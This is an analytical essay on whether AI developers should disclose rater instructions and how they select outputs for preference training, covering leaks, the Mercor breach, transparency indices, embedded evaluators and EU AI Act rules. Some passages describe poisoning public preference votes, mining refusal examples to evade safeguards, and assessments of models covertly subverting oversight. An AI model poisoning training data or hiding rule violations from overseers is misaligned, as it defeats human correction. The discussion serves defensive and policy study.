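Website owners read the guidelines. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gold* called the 2015 release "160 pages of SEO Gold" (SEO, or search engine optimization, means getting pages to rank higher). Cyrus Shepard, an SEO consultant, took a job as a rater and described it in Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*. Shepard's *Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* (April 2026) offered paying subscribers a tool for grading their own sites against the guidelines.

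None of this is necessarily harmful. Google wants site owners to use the guidelines to improve their pages. Suppose a site that publishes advice on cleaning products learns that raters value expertise. It could pay a chemist to check the advice, which would help readers, or it could invent a chemist and put the name at the top of the page. Publishing the criterion encourages both responses, and which one site owners choose depends largely on how easily raters or software can spot a fake.

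Google also limits what a site can gain by impressing raters, whose ratings help it evaluate changes to search but don't directly influence where a page ranks. Google (2023) repeated this in a later update. To rise in the results, a manipulator has to fool the ranking software, and Google keeps most of that software's details secret. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* article quotes a May 2026 post in which Google's John Mueller called the guidelines insightful but "not a guide for search ranking". The article adds that they are still a guide to what Google wants to rank.

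The marketing tools show that people adapt to published criteria, but not how much of the adaptation is manipulation or whether it works. Google has kept publishing the full text for eleven years, which is the best evidence that publication does only tolerable harm to a rating system. Google might have been less willing to publish it if the ratings had set rankings directly.

The objection is weaker for chatbots in one respect. Website owners can tailor the pages that search raters judge to published instructions, but the answers that chatbot raters compare usually come from the developer's own models, so outsiders can't rewrite them. Training may still push a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, such as a bias toward confident phrasing, but this can happen whether or not the instructions are public.

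Outsiders could exploit instructions for chatbot raters in other ways. Instructions on dangerous requests often need borderline examples, which someone could study to find a way around a chatbot's refusals. A propagandist could use a list of trusted websites to decide where to plant a story. Developers could reasonably withhold these details while publishing the general criteria, such as whether accuracy comes before warmth.

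### When the public supplies the votes

Gaming is a greater risk when anyone can be a rater. People can submit dishonest ratings on a site like Arena, or through the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT, to change what a model learns. This is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data.

A small number of votes can matter if they all concern a rare kind of comparison. Suppose a public dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 400 pair a religious reply to a grieving user with a secular one. Honest voters split evenly. A campaigner then adds 100 votes for religious replies, raising those replies' share of the vote from 50% to 60%. The added votes make up 0.1% of the dataset, but a Bradley–Terry model would score the religious replies 0.41 points higher than the secular ones. If the dataset had contained 40,000 of these comparisons, the same 100 votes would have raised the share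 only to 50.1%.

Movva and colleagues made a reward model much better at favoring safe answers by reversing a small share of Arena's votes, and an attacker might similarly make one worse. Unlike the researchers, an attacker can't search the whole dataset for the most influential pairs, but Arena's visitors write their own prompts and can steer the conversation toward a chosen subject.

The voting script that Singh and colleagues ran on Arena suggests that automation makes such attacks easier. Arena doesn't count votes cast after a model reveals its identity, which protects the leaderboard from someone trying to promote a particular company. This rule wouldn't stop someone from voting for every answer that mentions faith, because that person doesn't need to know which model wrote it.

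Here the selection protocol is more sensitive than the instructions, because an attacker who knew which contrasts were rare would know where false votes would have the most influence. But this is mainly a reason to delay disclosure. Once a developer has stopped collecting votes for a model, describing how it chose the outputs can't help anyone poison those votes, although it might help them poison the next round if the developer keeps the same method. Limiting how much one person can contribute would also reduce the risk.

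Publishing instructions gives a dishonest paid rater nothing new, because raters have already read them. Vendors can check for dishonest raters by comparing each rater's choices with those of others who saw the same pair, but this works better against one person than against a coordinated group.

### What leaked chatbot instructions revealed

In July 2023 Bloomberg described the instructions for people rating Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini. According to Search Engine Journal, raters considered whether answers were specific, fresh and coherent and contained verifiable evidence. Fortune's (2023) copy of the Bloomberg story reported that they had as little as three minutes for some tasks. Google told them they could rely on what they knew or on a quick web search. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* quotes one line from the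 guidelines: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug.

Google replied that its suppliers determine raters' working conditions, according to TechHQ's *Questionable ethics behind the training of the Google Bard AI?*. But whoever sets the deadlines, the rule about fact-checking limits how much the ratings can show about accuracy. A rater with three minutes might well choose a clearly written answer with the wrong dose over a clumsy one with the right dose. Readers can learn this from the instructions alone, but they would need the selection protocol to know how often the two answers gave different doses.

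In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change in the instructions that GlobalLogic, a Google vendor, gave to people rating Gemini. Raters had been able to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or math, but according to Android Authority, GlobalLogic had recently withdrawn that permission. A rule about skipping helps decide which comparisons enter the dataset and who judges them, so publishing it reveals part of the selection protocol. If nobody can skip a question about heart medication, the dataset will contain more ratings of medical answers, but a smaller share of them will come from people who know the subject.

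The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* reported on GlobalLogic again in September 2025, including on looser guardrails for hate speech. Raters also faced rapidly changing guidelines, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a summary of the investigation. Google replied that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms or models, which closely resembles its statement about search raters. The word "directly" leaves unclear whether Google used the ratings only to test Gemini. If it did, the instructions would show what Google measured, and any influence on the model would come through its engineers' later decisions.

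The vendor Surge AI supplied raters to Anthropic, among others. In July 2025, the magazine Inc. found that a set of Surge's safety guidelines was publicly accessible. Futurism reports that Surge had last updated them a year earlier and that they covered subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. Blum (2025), who wrote the Inc. article, highlighted a rule requiring raters to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". A critic in the article took this as evidence of a techno-solutionist outlook.

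A simpler explanation is that raters were sorting text into categories of dangerous content, and a claim that AI will take over isn't dangerous to read in the way that instructions for a weapon are. The rule could let a chatbot discuss AI takeover freely, which someone worried about it might also want. The rule is therefore weak evidence of what Surge or its clients believe about the risk. Because Surge worked for several developers, it would also be a mistake to treat the document as a statement of one chatbot's intended values.

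Later that month, Business Insider obtained a Surge spreadsheet listing the websites that raters working on Anthropic's models could and couldn't use. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) excerpts the report. Surge allowed Bloomberg, Harvard and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and banned *The New York Times* and Reddit. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the list had more than 120 approved sites and stayed in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out. Other project documents describe efforts to make the model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately.

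The ban on *The New York Times* doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic distrusts the paper. A vendor might ban a site because of copyright, or because raters can't get past its paywall. Copyright doesn't fully explain the list, though, since many approved sites also restrict the use of their content. Because the list doesn't give a reason for each entry, it shows which sites raters could consult but not what Anthropic wanted Claude to believe.

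Anthropic said the vendor had created the spreadsheet without its involvement, and that it hadn't known the document existed, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. It also said it couldn't validate the contents, so it is unclear whether raters were still using the list. If a disclosure rule covered only documents the developer wrote, a developer could comply and still leave out instructions that shaped its data. To prevent this, the rule would have to make developers collect the instructions their vendors write.

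Scale AI had made a similar mistake earlier in 2025 with documents for clients including Meta and xAI. Blum notes that it began to restrict access after Business Insider reported that anyone could open them. The files were further evidence of weak security, and most public discussion was about access rather than the values Meta or xAI wanted raters to reward.

These leaks are harder to interpret than Google's search guidelines, whose readers know that Google approved the text, when it took effect and what changed. A leaked file may contain only one project's instructions from one month, with no indication of whether the developer later replaced them or discarded the resulting ratings. Developers who object that leaks misrepresent their values could rebut them most convincingly by publishing their current instructions.

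### The Mercor breach

Earlier leaks came from open folders, but in 2026 hackers breached Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data and assess model outputs. In late March, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed the breach, but reports that the hackers also had clients' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed.

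The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that, according to the hackers and court filings, the stolen data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It adds that the breach may have exposed labeling protocols and criteria for selecting data. The listed files account for nearly all of the four terabytes reportedly stolen, but instructions could still have leaked, because thousands of pages of text would take up well under one gigabyte.

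Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation, a spokesman told Bindley (2026) of *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic declined to comment. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and Mercor was telling investors that it could raise money at twice its previous valuation. Meta had not resumed work by then. Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, up 70%, according to a report in The Information that the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (2026) summarized.

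Meta's decision suggests that it values its training methods highly, but the breach also exposed personal records, and Mercor soon faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. Any large client might step back from a supplier with those problems. OpenAI may have continued because it concluded that nothing important had leaked, or because it needed the data too much to stop.

An earlier case is easier to interpret because it involved no stolen personal data. After Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI in 2025, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave the vendor because rival labs feared leaks of strategic and technical information, according to *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Google apparently thought a competitor could learn something valuable from its projects. This supports the claim that some of the material is commercially sensitive, though it doesn't show whether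 the sensitive part is the instructions, the finished data or the choice of tasks.

The finished data probably has the clearest price. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the thieves allegedly offered Mercor's data for $1 million, while the company pays its experts more than $1.5 million a day. A rival could train on expert answers immediately but would still have to hire experts to apply a page of rating criteria. The argument for keeping expensive data secret therefore doesn't automatically apply to the criteria.

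Developers also accept some risk of leaks by sharing vendors with their competitors. In December 2026 the head of Mercor confirmed that it had Chinese clients, which bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and denied helping them copy American models, according to Kulikova's summary of a Forbes article for the Russian outlet RB.RU. Forbes had reported a month earlier that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. A vendor can honor every confidentiality agreement and still apply what it has learned about writing good instructions to its next project, so instructions are unlikely to stay secret for long, even without theft.

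### How long secrecy can last

A rough calculation shows why instructions are hard to keep private. Suppose everyone who can read a document has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, where n is the number of readers:

| People with access | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
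| 10,000 | 63% |
| 40,000 | 98% |

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and few documents go to every rater a vendor employs. Nondisclosure agreements deter some people, and vendors can split projects so that each rater sees only part of the instructions. But the calculation also leaves out mistakes like those behind the Surge and Scale leaks, where one badly set sharing permission exposed a file to everyone. Developers can limit access to the criteria, but the raters who apply them still have to read them.

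A selection protocol is easier to keep secret than rater instructions, because the developer's engineers can generate, pair and discard outputs without telling raters how. Perhaps a hundred people need to know the protocol. Raters see the answers they compare, but not the ones the developer removed beforehand.

Rater instructions therefore tend to become public before selection methods do. The public learns from old or partial documents what some raters were supposed to reward, but not how developers chose the answers for them to compare.

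## Disclosure proposals, transparency scores and embedded auditors

Researchers were asking developers to disclose these choices deliberately well before the Surge and Scale AI files came to light. In 2023, a team surveying the problems of RLHF listed the details that companies should share with the public, auditors or both if they use the method for high-stakes applications. Five items concern human feedback, and the team explained what each could expose:

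| What to disclose | Problems it could expose |
|---|---|
| How the developer pretrained the model, and on what data | Biases the model had before any feedback |
| How it selected and trained raters | Malicious, unrepresentative or incapable raters |
| "The process by which examples were selected to obtain feedback" | Unrepresentative examples, or too few designed to provoke bad behavior |
| The type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores | Feedback too scarce or too simple to convey what raters want |
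| Checks on quality and on agreement between raters | Poor quality control |

Under the third item, a developer that collects examples through a public app should also explain how it guards against data poisoning.

This item comes closest to a selection protocol, but "examples" could mean prompts, answers or both. The team's concerns about representativeness and provoking bad behavior seem to fit prompts better. A developer could report that it drew its prompts at random from real conversations, including the one about bleach, without mentioning that every answer raters saw was accurate. In the Meta training experiment, models learned very different amounts when the answers changed but the prompts stayed the same. A rule based on this list would therefore need to mention candidate outputs explicitly.

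Other items cover parts of the protocol indirectly. A report on quality control could include a rule like NVIDIA's, which removed pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The team also wanted developers to explain how their reward models handle disagreement, for example by treating it as noise. Someone who knew which replies raters had compared, and that the reward model gave each reply a single score, could anticipate the problem in the example of the three replies to a grieving user.

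The team recognized that publishing details could help others build powerful models and misuse them. They answered that a developer can often describe a safety measure without enough detail for anyone to copy it, and can otherwise disclose it privately to an auditor. This seems right for much of a selection protocol. A rival learns little from the statement that raters rarely compared an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, but might learn a lot from a pairing rule that took months of experiments to find. The team left others to decide which items should be public.

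In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues had proposed a different kind of document, the Reward Report, which records what a system is supposed to optimize and the assumptions behind that choice. The developer updates it as the system changes. Such updates would suit preference data, since developers often change how they collect it partway through a project. But a developer can record its intentions carefully and still not notice that an important comparison is missing, so a Reward Report would also need to describe the outputs raters saw.

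### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The most systematic recent attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards companies one point for each of 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their main models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, with an AI agent helping to search. They then gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

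In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The drop partly reflects tougher scoring, since the team replaced some indicators and made others harder to meet. But the team also found companies withholding information they had previously disclosed. A journal published the same edition in 2026 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026), and there doesn't seem to be a newer one.

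Three indicators bear most directly on preference data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the full rules for each and shows that OpenAI scored zero on all three for its o3 model.

The first, "Instructions for data generation", covers a developer's five largest sources of data made by people. For each source, the question is "what instructions does the developer provide for data generation?" If a vendor manages the raters, the developer must disclose the instructions it gave the vendor. This would have covered much of what developers tell raters to reward, but not documents that vendors write themselves, like the Surge spreadsheet.

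To earn the point for "data replicability", a developer only has to list all the training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and say where to get it, although the requirement to describe data "in enough detail to be externally replicable" sounds more demanding. The rule therefore doesn't cover ratings that a company collected for its own use. It uses two of the three criteria on data in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. It omits the third, which covers how developers selected and labeled their data, including data they can't share.

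"Model objectives" requires, for every training stage the developer describes, "a clear description of the associated learning objectives" or of how the stage changed the model. The sample answer's one sentence on RLHF says that it aligns the model's outputs with human preference judgments. A developer could give that answer whether its raters had compared religious replies with secular ones or only secular replies with one another.

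None of the 34 indicators on data, computing and training methods covers how a developer chooses the outputs that raters compare. Chalkidis's ten questions didn't cover this either. The closest is a sample answer about the purpose of synthetic data, in which an imaginary developer names the model it uses to write candidate outputs for raters. A developer that followed this example would disclose the source model but wouldn't have to disclose the temperature or the pairing rule. Three indicators on data processing could cover discarded pairs, but the sample answers are about steps such as removing duplicates and detecting languages.

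Across these 34 indicators, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It did better on testing, with points for publishing its evaluations of the model's capabilities and risks. The system cards similarly devote much more space to a model's behavior than to the feedback that shaped it.

A high score doesn't mean that a company is open about its raters. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM built its model from public datasets, web pages, licensed data and model-generated data. It didn't list any new data created or labeled by people, so it may have had no rater instructions to disclose. In the 2024 edition, several companies provided new information by clarifying that they didn't use human labor. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* credits Anthropic for disclosing where its data came from. Those sources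 included data-labeling services and paid contractors, so Anthropic had much more to explain than IBM did.

The research group EleutherAI argued that the first edition of the Index really measured how well companies document commercial products. That criticism still partly applies, because many indicators cover matters useful to customers, such as terms of use and distribution, and a company can earn those points without revealing anything about its preference data. But the Index does test whether disclosures are specific. For example, OpenAI got no credit for writing that it used "rigorous filtering" to maintain the quality of its data.

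Another indicator covers confidential disclosure, and a developer can earn the point by naming a financially independent third party with direct access to its training data. OpenAI named no such party for o3, but agreements it signed in November 2026 might now qualify.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all safety-relevant information, for example about training, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would instead examine the information privately and publish their conclusions.

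OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive if an assessment calls for it, which includes source code and "training and evaluation data". Preference data could fall under that heading, but none of the four assessments focuses on it:

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Material the assessor can see |
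|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Relevant training data, versions of the model saved during training, records of changes to training |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
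| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

Apollo Research has the clearest reason to look at preference data. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. If a model breaks a rule while completing a task, raters might prefer an answer that admits this to one that hides it, but that preference is measurable only if some pairs contain both. If every answer hides the violation, the model can't learn from the labels to admit it, however honest the raters are. An assessor investigating incentives could reasonably ask how often raters compared the two kinds of answer.

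The same assessor would have less reason to ask whether raters saw both religious and secular replies to a grieving user. Prioritizing deception and subversion makes sense for six people with four months, but these assessments will probably tell people little about where a chatbot's moral or political outlook came from.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower arrangement, in which Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's alignment tests. They can read models' unedited reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. But that reasoning wouldn't show which outputs raters had compared when OpenAI trained the models. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, so if OpenAI refused a request for preference data, the public would at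 least find out.

Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

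METR's access at Anthropic is broader, so its staff could presumably examine preference data if they thought it relevant. The first big test of the relationship concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not preference data, but it is still the best evidence of what happens when an assessor wants to publish sensitive details.

### Who decides what the public sees

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

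Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

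The same explanation could easily apply to a selection protocol, because a better way of choosing outputs would help a competitor. Suppose METR found that Anthropic's raters had almost never compared a religious reply with a secular one. Anthropic might remove the names of the source models and the pairing rule but leave the finding. Readers would then know not to attribute the chatbot's secular tone to the raters, though they would have to take METR's word for it. If Anthropic also removed the finding, readers might learn only that something about preference data had been removed.

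OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. The limit on using staff conversations could matter for preference data, since the reason a team discarded a set of comparisons may exist only in an engineer's memory.

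Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so it may be able to act on a problem the public never hears about, but it belongs to the organization Transluce is assessing.

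The assessors' right to describe these limits makes redaction less damaging, because a company that removed every important detail would still have to let readers know it had done so. But only people who have seen the unredacted evidence can judge whether the company was protecting a valuable method or avoiding embarrassment.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight. All of these agreements are also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to them under public pressure and could offer less next time, except where a law requires more.

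### The same disclosure at three levels of detail

How much would a developer have to write? Meta's Community Alignment dataset makes a convenient example because the company has already published how it generated the answers and what it told raters. A public summary might look like this:

> *Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds are in languages other than English. Raters chose among four answers, all written by one Llama model. For the first prompt in a conversation, the model wrote three answers together, with an instruction to express diverse values, and Meta added the model's default answer. For later prompts, the model wrote all four together. Meta told raters to follow their own opinions. In earlier tests of this method, 60% of answer sets included one expressing traditional values, compared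 with 15% when models wrote each answer independently. Meta has not measured how often the answers differed in accuracy.*

The last sentence is invented to show how a developer could report a gap in its knowledge. The rest comes from the published study and is about as long as a paragraph in a system card.

A reader can tell from this summary that raters probably had a real choice between traditional and secular answers. Raters never saw answers from another company's model, so the answers may all share Llama's habits of style. A reader interested in the bleach question can see from the last sentence that they shouldn't assume the raters taught the model to be accurate. But readers need the data to check any of this, because the summary would look just as convincing if Meta had described the method wrongly and kept the data private.

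An auditor would need a longer record to catch this:

| What the record contains | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, temperature and generation instructions | Whether the model produces similar answers under the same settings |
| Number of answer sets at each stage, from generation to the final dataset | Whether the developer has accounted for every set it removed |
| The discarded sets, any ratings they received, and the reason for each removal | Whether the developer threw out choices it disliked |
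| The order in which raters saw the answers | Whether the default answer had an advantage because of its position |
| Dated copies of the instructions from both the developer and its vendors | Whether the criteria changed partway through |
| A list of the models trained on the data | Whether the comparisons influenced any product |

The third row would have been especially informative for Llama 2, because an auditor could have counted the pairs that Meta left out of its safety data.

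An auditor could check a random sample instead of reading all 233,319 comparisons. If a developer said that 60% of its answer sets included a traditional answer, the share in a random sample of 400 sets would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. Even 20 sets would often expose a large exaggeration. The auditor would expect about 12 of them to include a traditional answer if the claim were true, but only three if the real share were 15%.

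The same approach can set an upper limit on how common a rare problem is. If an auditor read 400 randomly chosen discarded sets and found none that the developer had removed because of the rater's choice, they could be 95% confident that such cases made up less than 0.75% of all discards. This works only if the auditor draws the sample from complete records, because a developer that picked the 400 sets could leave out any it had removed for that reason.

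For full replication, outsiders would need everything in the auditor's record plus the complete data, the code, the source model and the training settings. They could then, for example, keep Community Alignment's prompts but have the same Llama model write each answer independently, recruit new raters, and train one model on each dataset. If the two models expressed different values, the method of generating answers would be the likely cause. Outsiders could also reverse some of the raters' choices, as Movva and colleagues did with Arena's data, to find out which comparisons had the most influence.

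The results wouldn't match exactly, because models write different answers each time and a new group of raters would have different opinions. Some information would also have to stay private. Raters may mention their health or religion when they explain a choice, and removing their names doesn't always make them anonymous.

Meta loses little by allowing full replication in this case because it built the dataset for other researchers to use. A company that has paid millions of dollars for ratings it wants to keep from competitors would have to include them in the replication package. It could instead let an auditor run the experiments on the company's computers, though the agreements at OpenAI suggest it would want a say in which experiments the auditor ran and which results the auditor published.

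## What the EU AI Act requires developers to document

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their assessors access voluntarily, but developers that release models in the European Union also have legal duties. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2, 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their developers. The Act's documentation rules don't mention raters or the outputs they compare, so what developers must disclose about either depends on how one interprets the rules' broader phrases about data and training.

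### What the law itself requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties. Developers must write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They must give a shorter set of information to companies that build products on the model. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must also have a copyright policy, which has little to do with preference data.

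*Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Developers must describe their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and what they designed the model to optimize for. They must also explain where their data came from, how they obtained, selected and filtered it, and how they checked it for biases.

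The requirement to state what the model optimizes for is as easy to satisfy as the similar indicator in the Transparency Index, since a developer could simply name raters' preferences. The duty to explain how the data "was obtained and selected" is more useful, because this is what a selection protocol describes. But the annex requires these details only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and a developer could argue that one general sentence about human feedback is enough.

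Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also describe in detail how they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". Training on raters' comparisons is a standard way to align a model, so this requirement is probably the strongest legal basis for asking them how they select the outputs raters compare.

Companies that build on a model are entitled to much less. *Annex XII* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer to tell them the type and origin of the data and the methods used to curate it. They have no right to learn why the developer made its design choices or what the model optimizes for.

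### The Code of Practice form

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, provide a form for the technical documentation. Seven fields of the *Model Documentation Form* could cover preference data:

| Field | Recommended length | Who can see it | What it could reveal |
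|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the training process | 400 words | Authorities | Whether the developer trained on human preferences |
| Decision rationale | 200 words | Authorities | Why it chose one pairing rule over another |
| How data was obtained and selected | 300 words | Authorities | How people labeled the data, and which models wrote synthetic data |
| Scope and main characteristics | 200 words | Authorities | Topics, countries and languages |
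| Data curation methods | 300 words | Authorities and customers | Filters and discarded pairs |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data | 400 words | Authorities | Filters for illegal content |
| Measures to detect biases | 200 words | Authorities | Whether the developer checked if the outputs favored one outlook |

The AI Office and national regulators see these answers only if the AI Office requests them. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can cover only strictly necessary items. Customers receive the fields meant for them without having to ask.

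The form includes a sample description of a training process. In the last step, the model is "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning ten passes through the data. The stated purpose is to align the model with human values and make it more useful. The sample leaves out where the outputs came from, how the developer paired them and what the developer told the raters. Developers will probably take the sample as a guide to how much detail the AI Office expects.

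The recommended lengths add up to 2,000 words for the whole of training. The sample public summary of Community Alignment in the previous section is about 115 words, so it would fit in the 300 words recommended for the field on how data was obtained and selected. But the developer also has to cover web pages, books, computer code and all other training data in that field, so preference data might get only a sentence.

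How much that sentence reveals could depend on whether candidate outputs count as synthetic data. If they do, the developer should describe the "models and methods" it used to generate them, which could include the source models, the temperature and any instruction to write diverse answers. If the developer treats the comparisons purely as human-labeled data, it only has to describe how people labeled them. The more natural reading is that the comparisons are both synthetic and human-labeled, since a model wrote the answers and a person judged them, but the form doesn't make this explicit.

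There is no separate field for rater instructions. This is a little surprising, because Bommasani also helped create the Transparency Index, which has an indicator for them. A developer could describe its instructions as one of the "methods and resources used to annotate data", but it doesn't have to attach the instructions themselves.

### What the public summary covers

The public has no right to see the form but gets a separate summary. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover data from every stage of training, including alignment. Developers therefore can't omit preference data, but they can usually describe it very briefly.

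A developer that paid a vendor to collect comparisons reports them in a box for other sources of data, where the examples include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider". The box requires a narrative description but sets no minimum length. A developer might satisfy it by writing, "We paid vendors to have people rate model answers in several languages." Readers would learn that raters were involved, but not what they compared.

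AI feedback has its own section, where developers must name any model on the market that they used to generate synthetic data. The instructions describe training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", which doesn't fit every kind of preference data. A developer that used DPO on answers from a competitor's model should name that model. If the answers came from the model being trained, it isn't clear whether that model counts as "another" one. If the developer trained a reward model on the answers, they influenced the main model only indirectly. So a developer that collects on-policy data and trains a reward model on it, as is common, has the best case for leaving this section out.

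Users' thumbs-up ratings belong in the summary's section on user data, where a developer ticks "yes" and describes the service that collected them. If the rules had applied when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the summary might have shown that OpenAI trained on data from ChatGPT, but it wouldn't have shown that OpenAI had started to reward the model for thumbs-ups. Developers also need to update the summary only every six months, unless new data makes a significant difference sooner, and OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update after three days.

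Developers must name a public dataset only if it is large, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind, such as text, that they used. Preference datasets are far smaller than this. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, including Community Alignment. The threshold would be 300 billion tokens. Even at 1,000 tokens per comparison, Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons come to about 233 million tokens, so the threshold is about 1,300 times larger. The developer could describe its smaller sources in general terms without naming Community Alignment, although a dataset this size can have a large effect on a model's values.

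The Commission wanted the summary to help people exercise their rights under EU law, so the template requires specific details only where people need them for that purpose. A novelist whose book ended up in the training data, for example, may have a copyright claim. To help people pursue such claims, developers have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. A religious user whose chatbot never mentions faith has no obvious claim under EU law.

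The Commission mentions two purposes that would justify disclosing more about preference data. It wants companies that build on models to be able to assess the diversity of the training data, and researchers to be able to evaluate a model's limitations. Both groups would benefit from knowing how often raters saw answers that expressed different values. But the Commission also chose to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

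### Four choices and three audiences

None of these documents expressly requires a developer to disclose any of the four choices below. The table shows which ones they arguably cover:

| Choice | AI Office, on request | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of candidate outputs | Arguably covered, as models used to generate synthetic data | Arguably covered, as the type and origin of data | Arguably covered, if the outputs count as synthetic data |
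| Pairing rule | Arguably covered, as how data was selected | Arguably covered, as a curation method | Omitted |
| Rater instructions | Arguably covered, as a method of labeling | Omitted | Omitted |
| Rater pool | Arguably covered, as a resource for labeling | Omitted | Arguably covered, in the description of human-labeled data |

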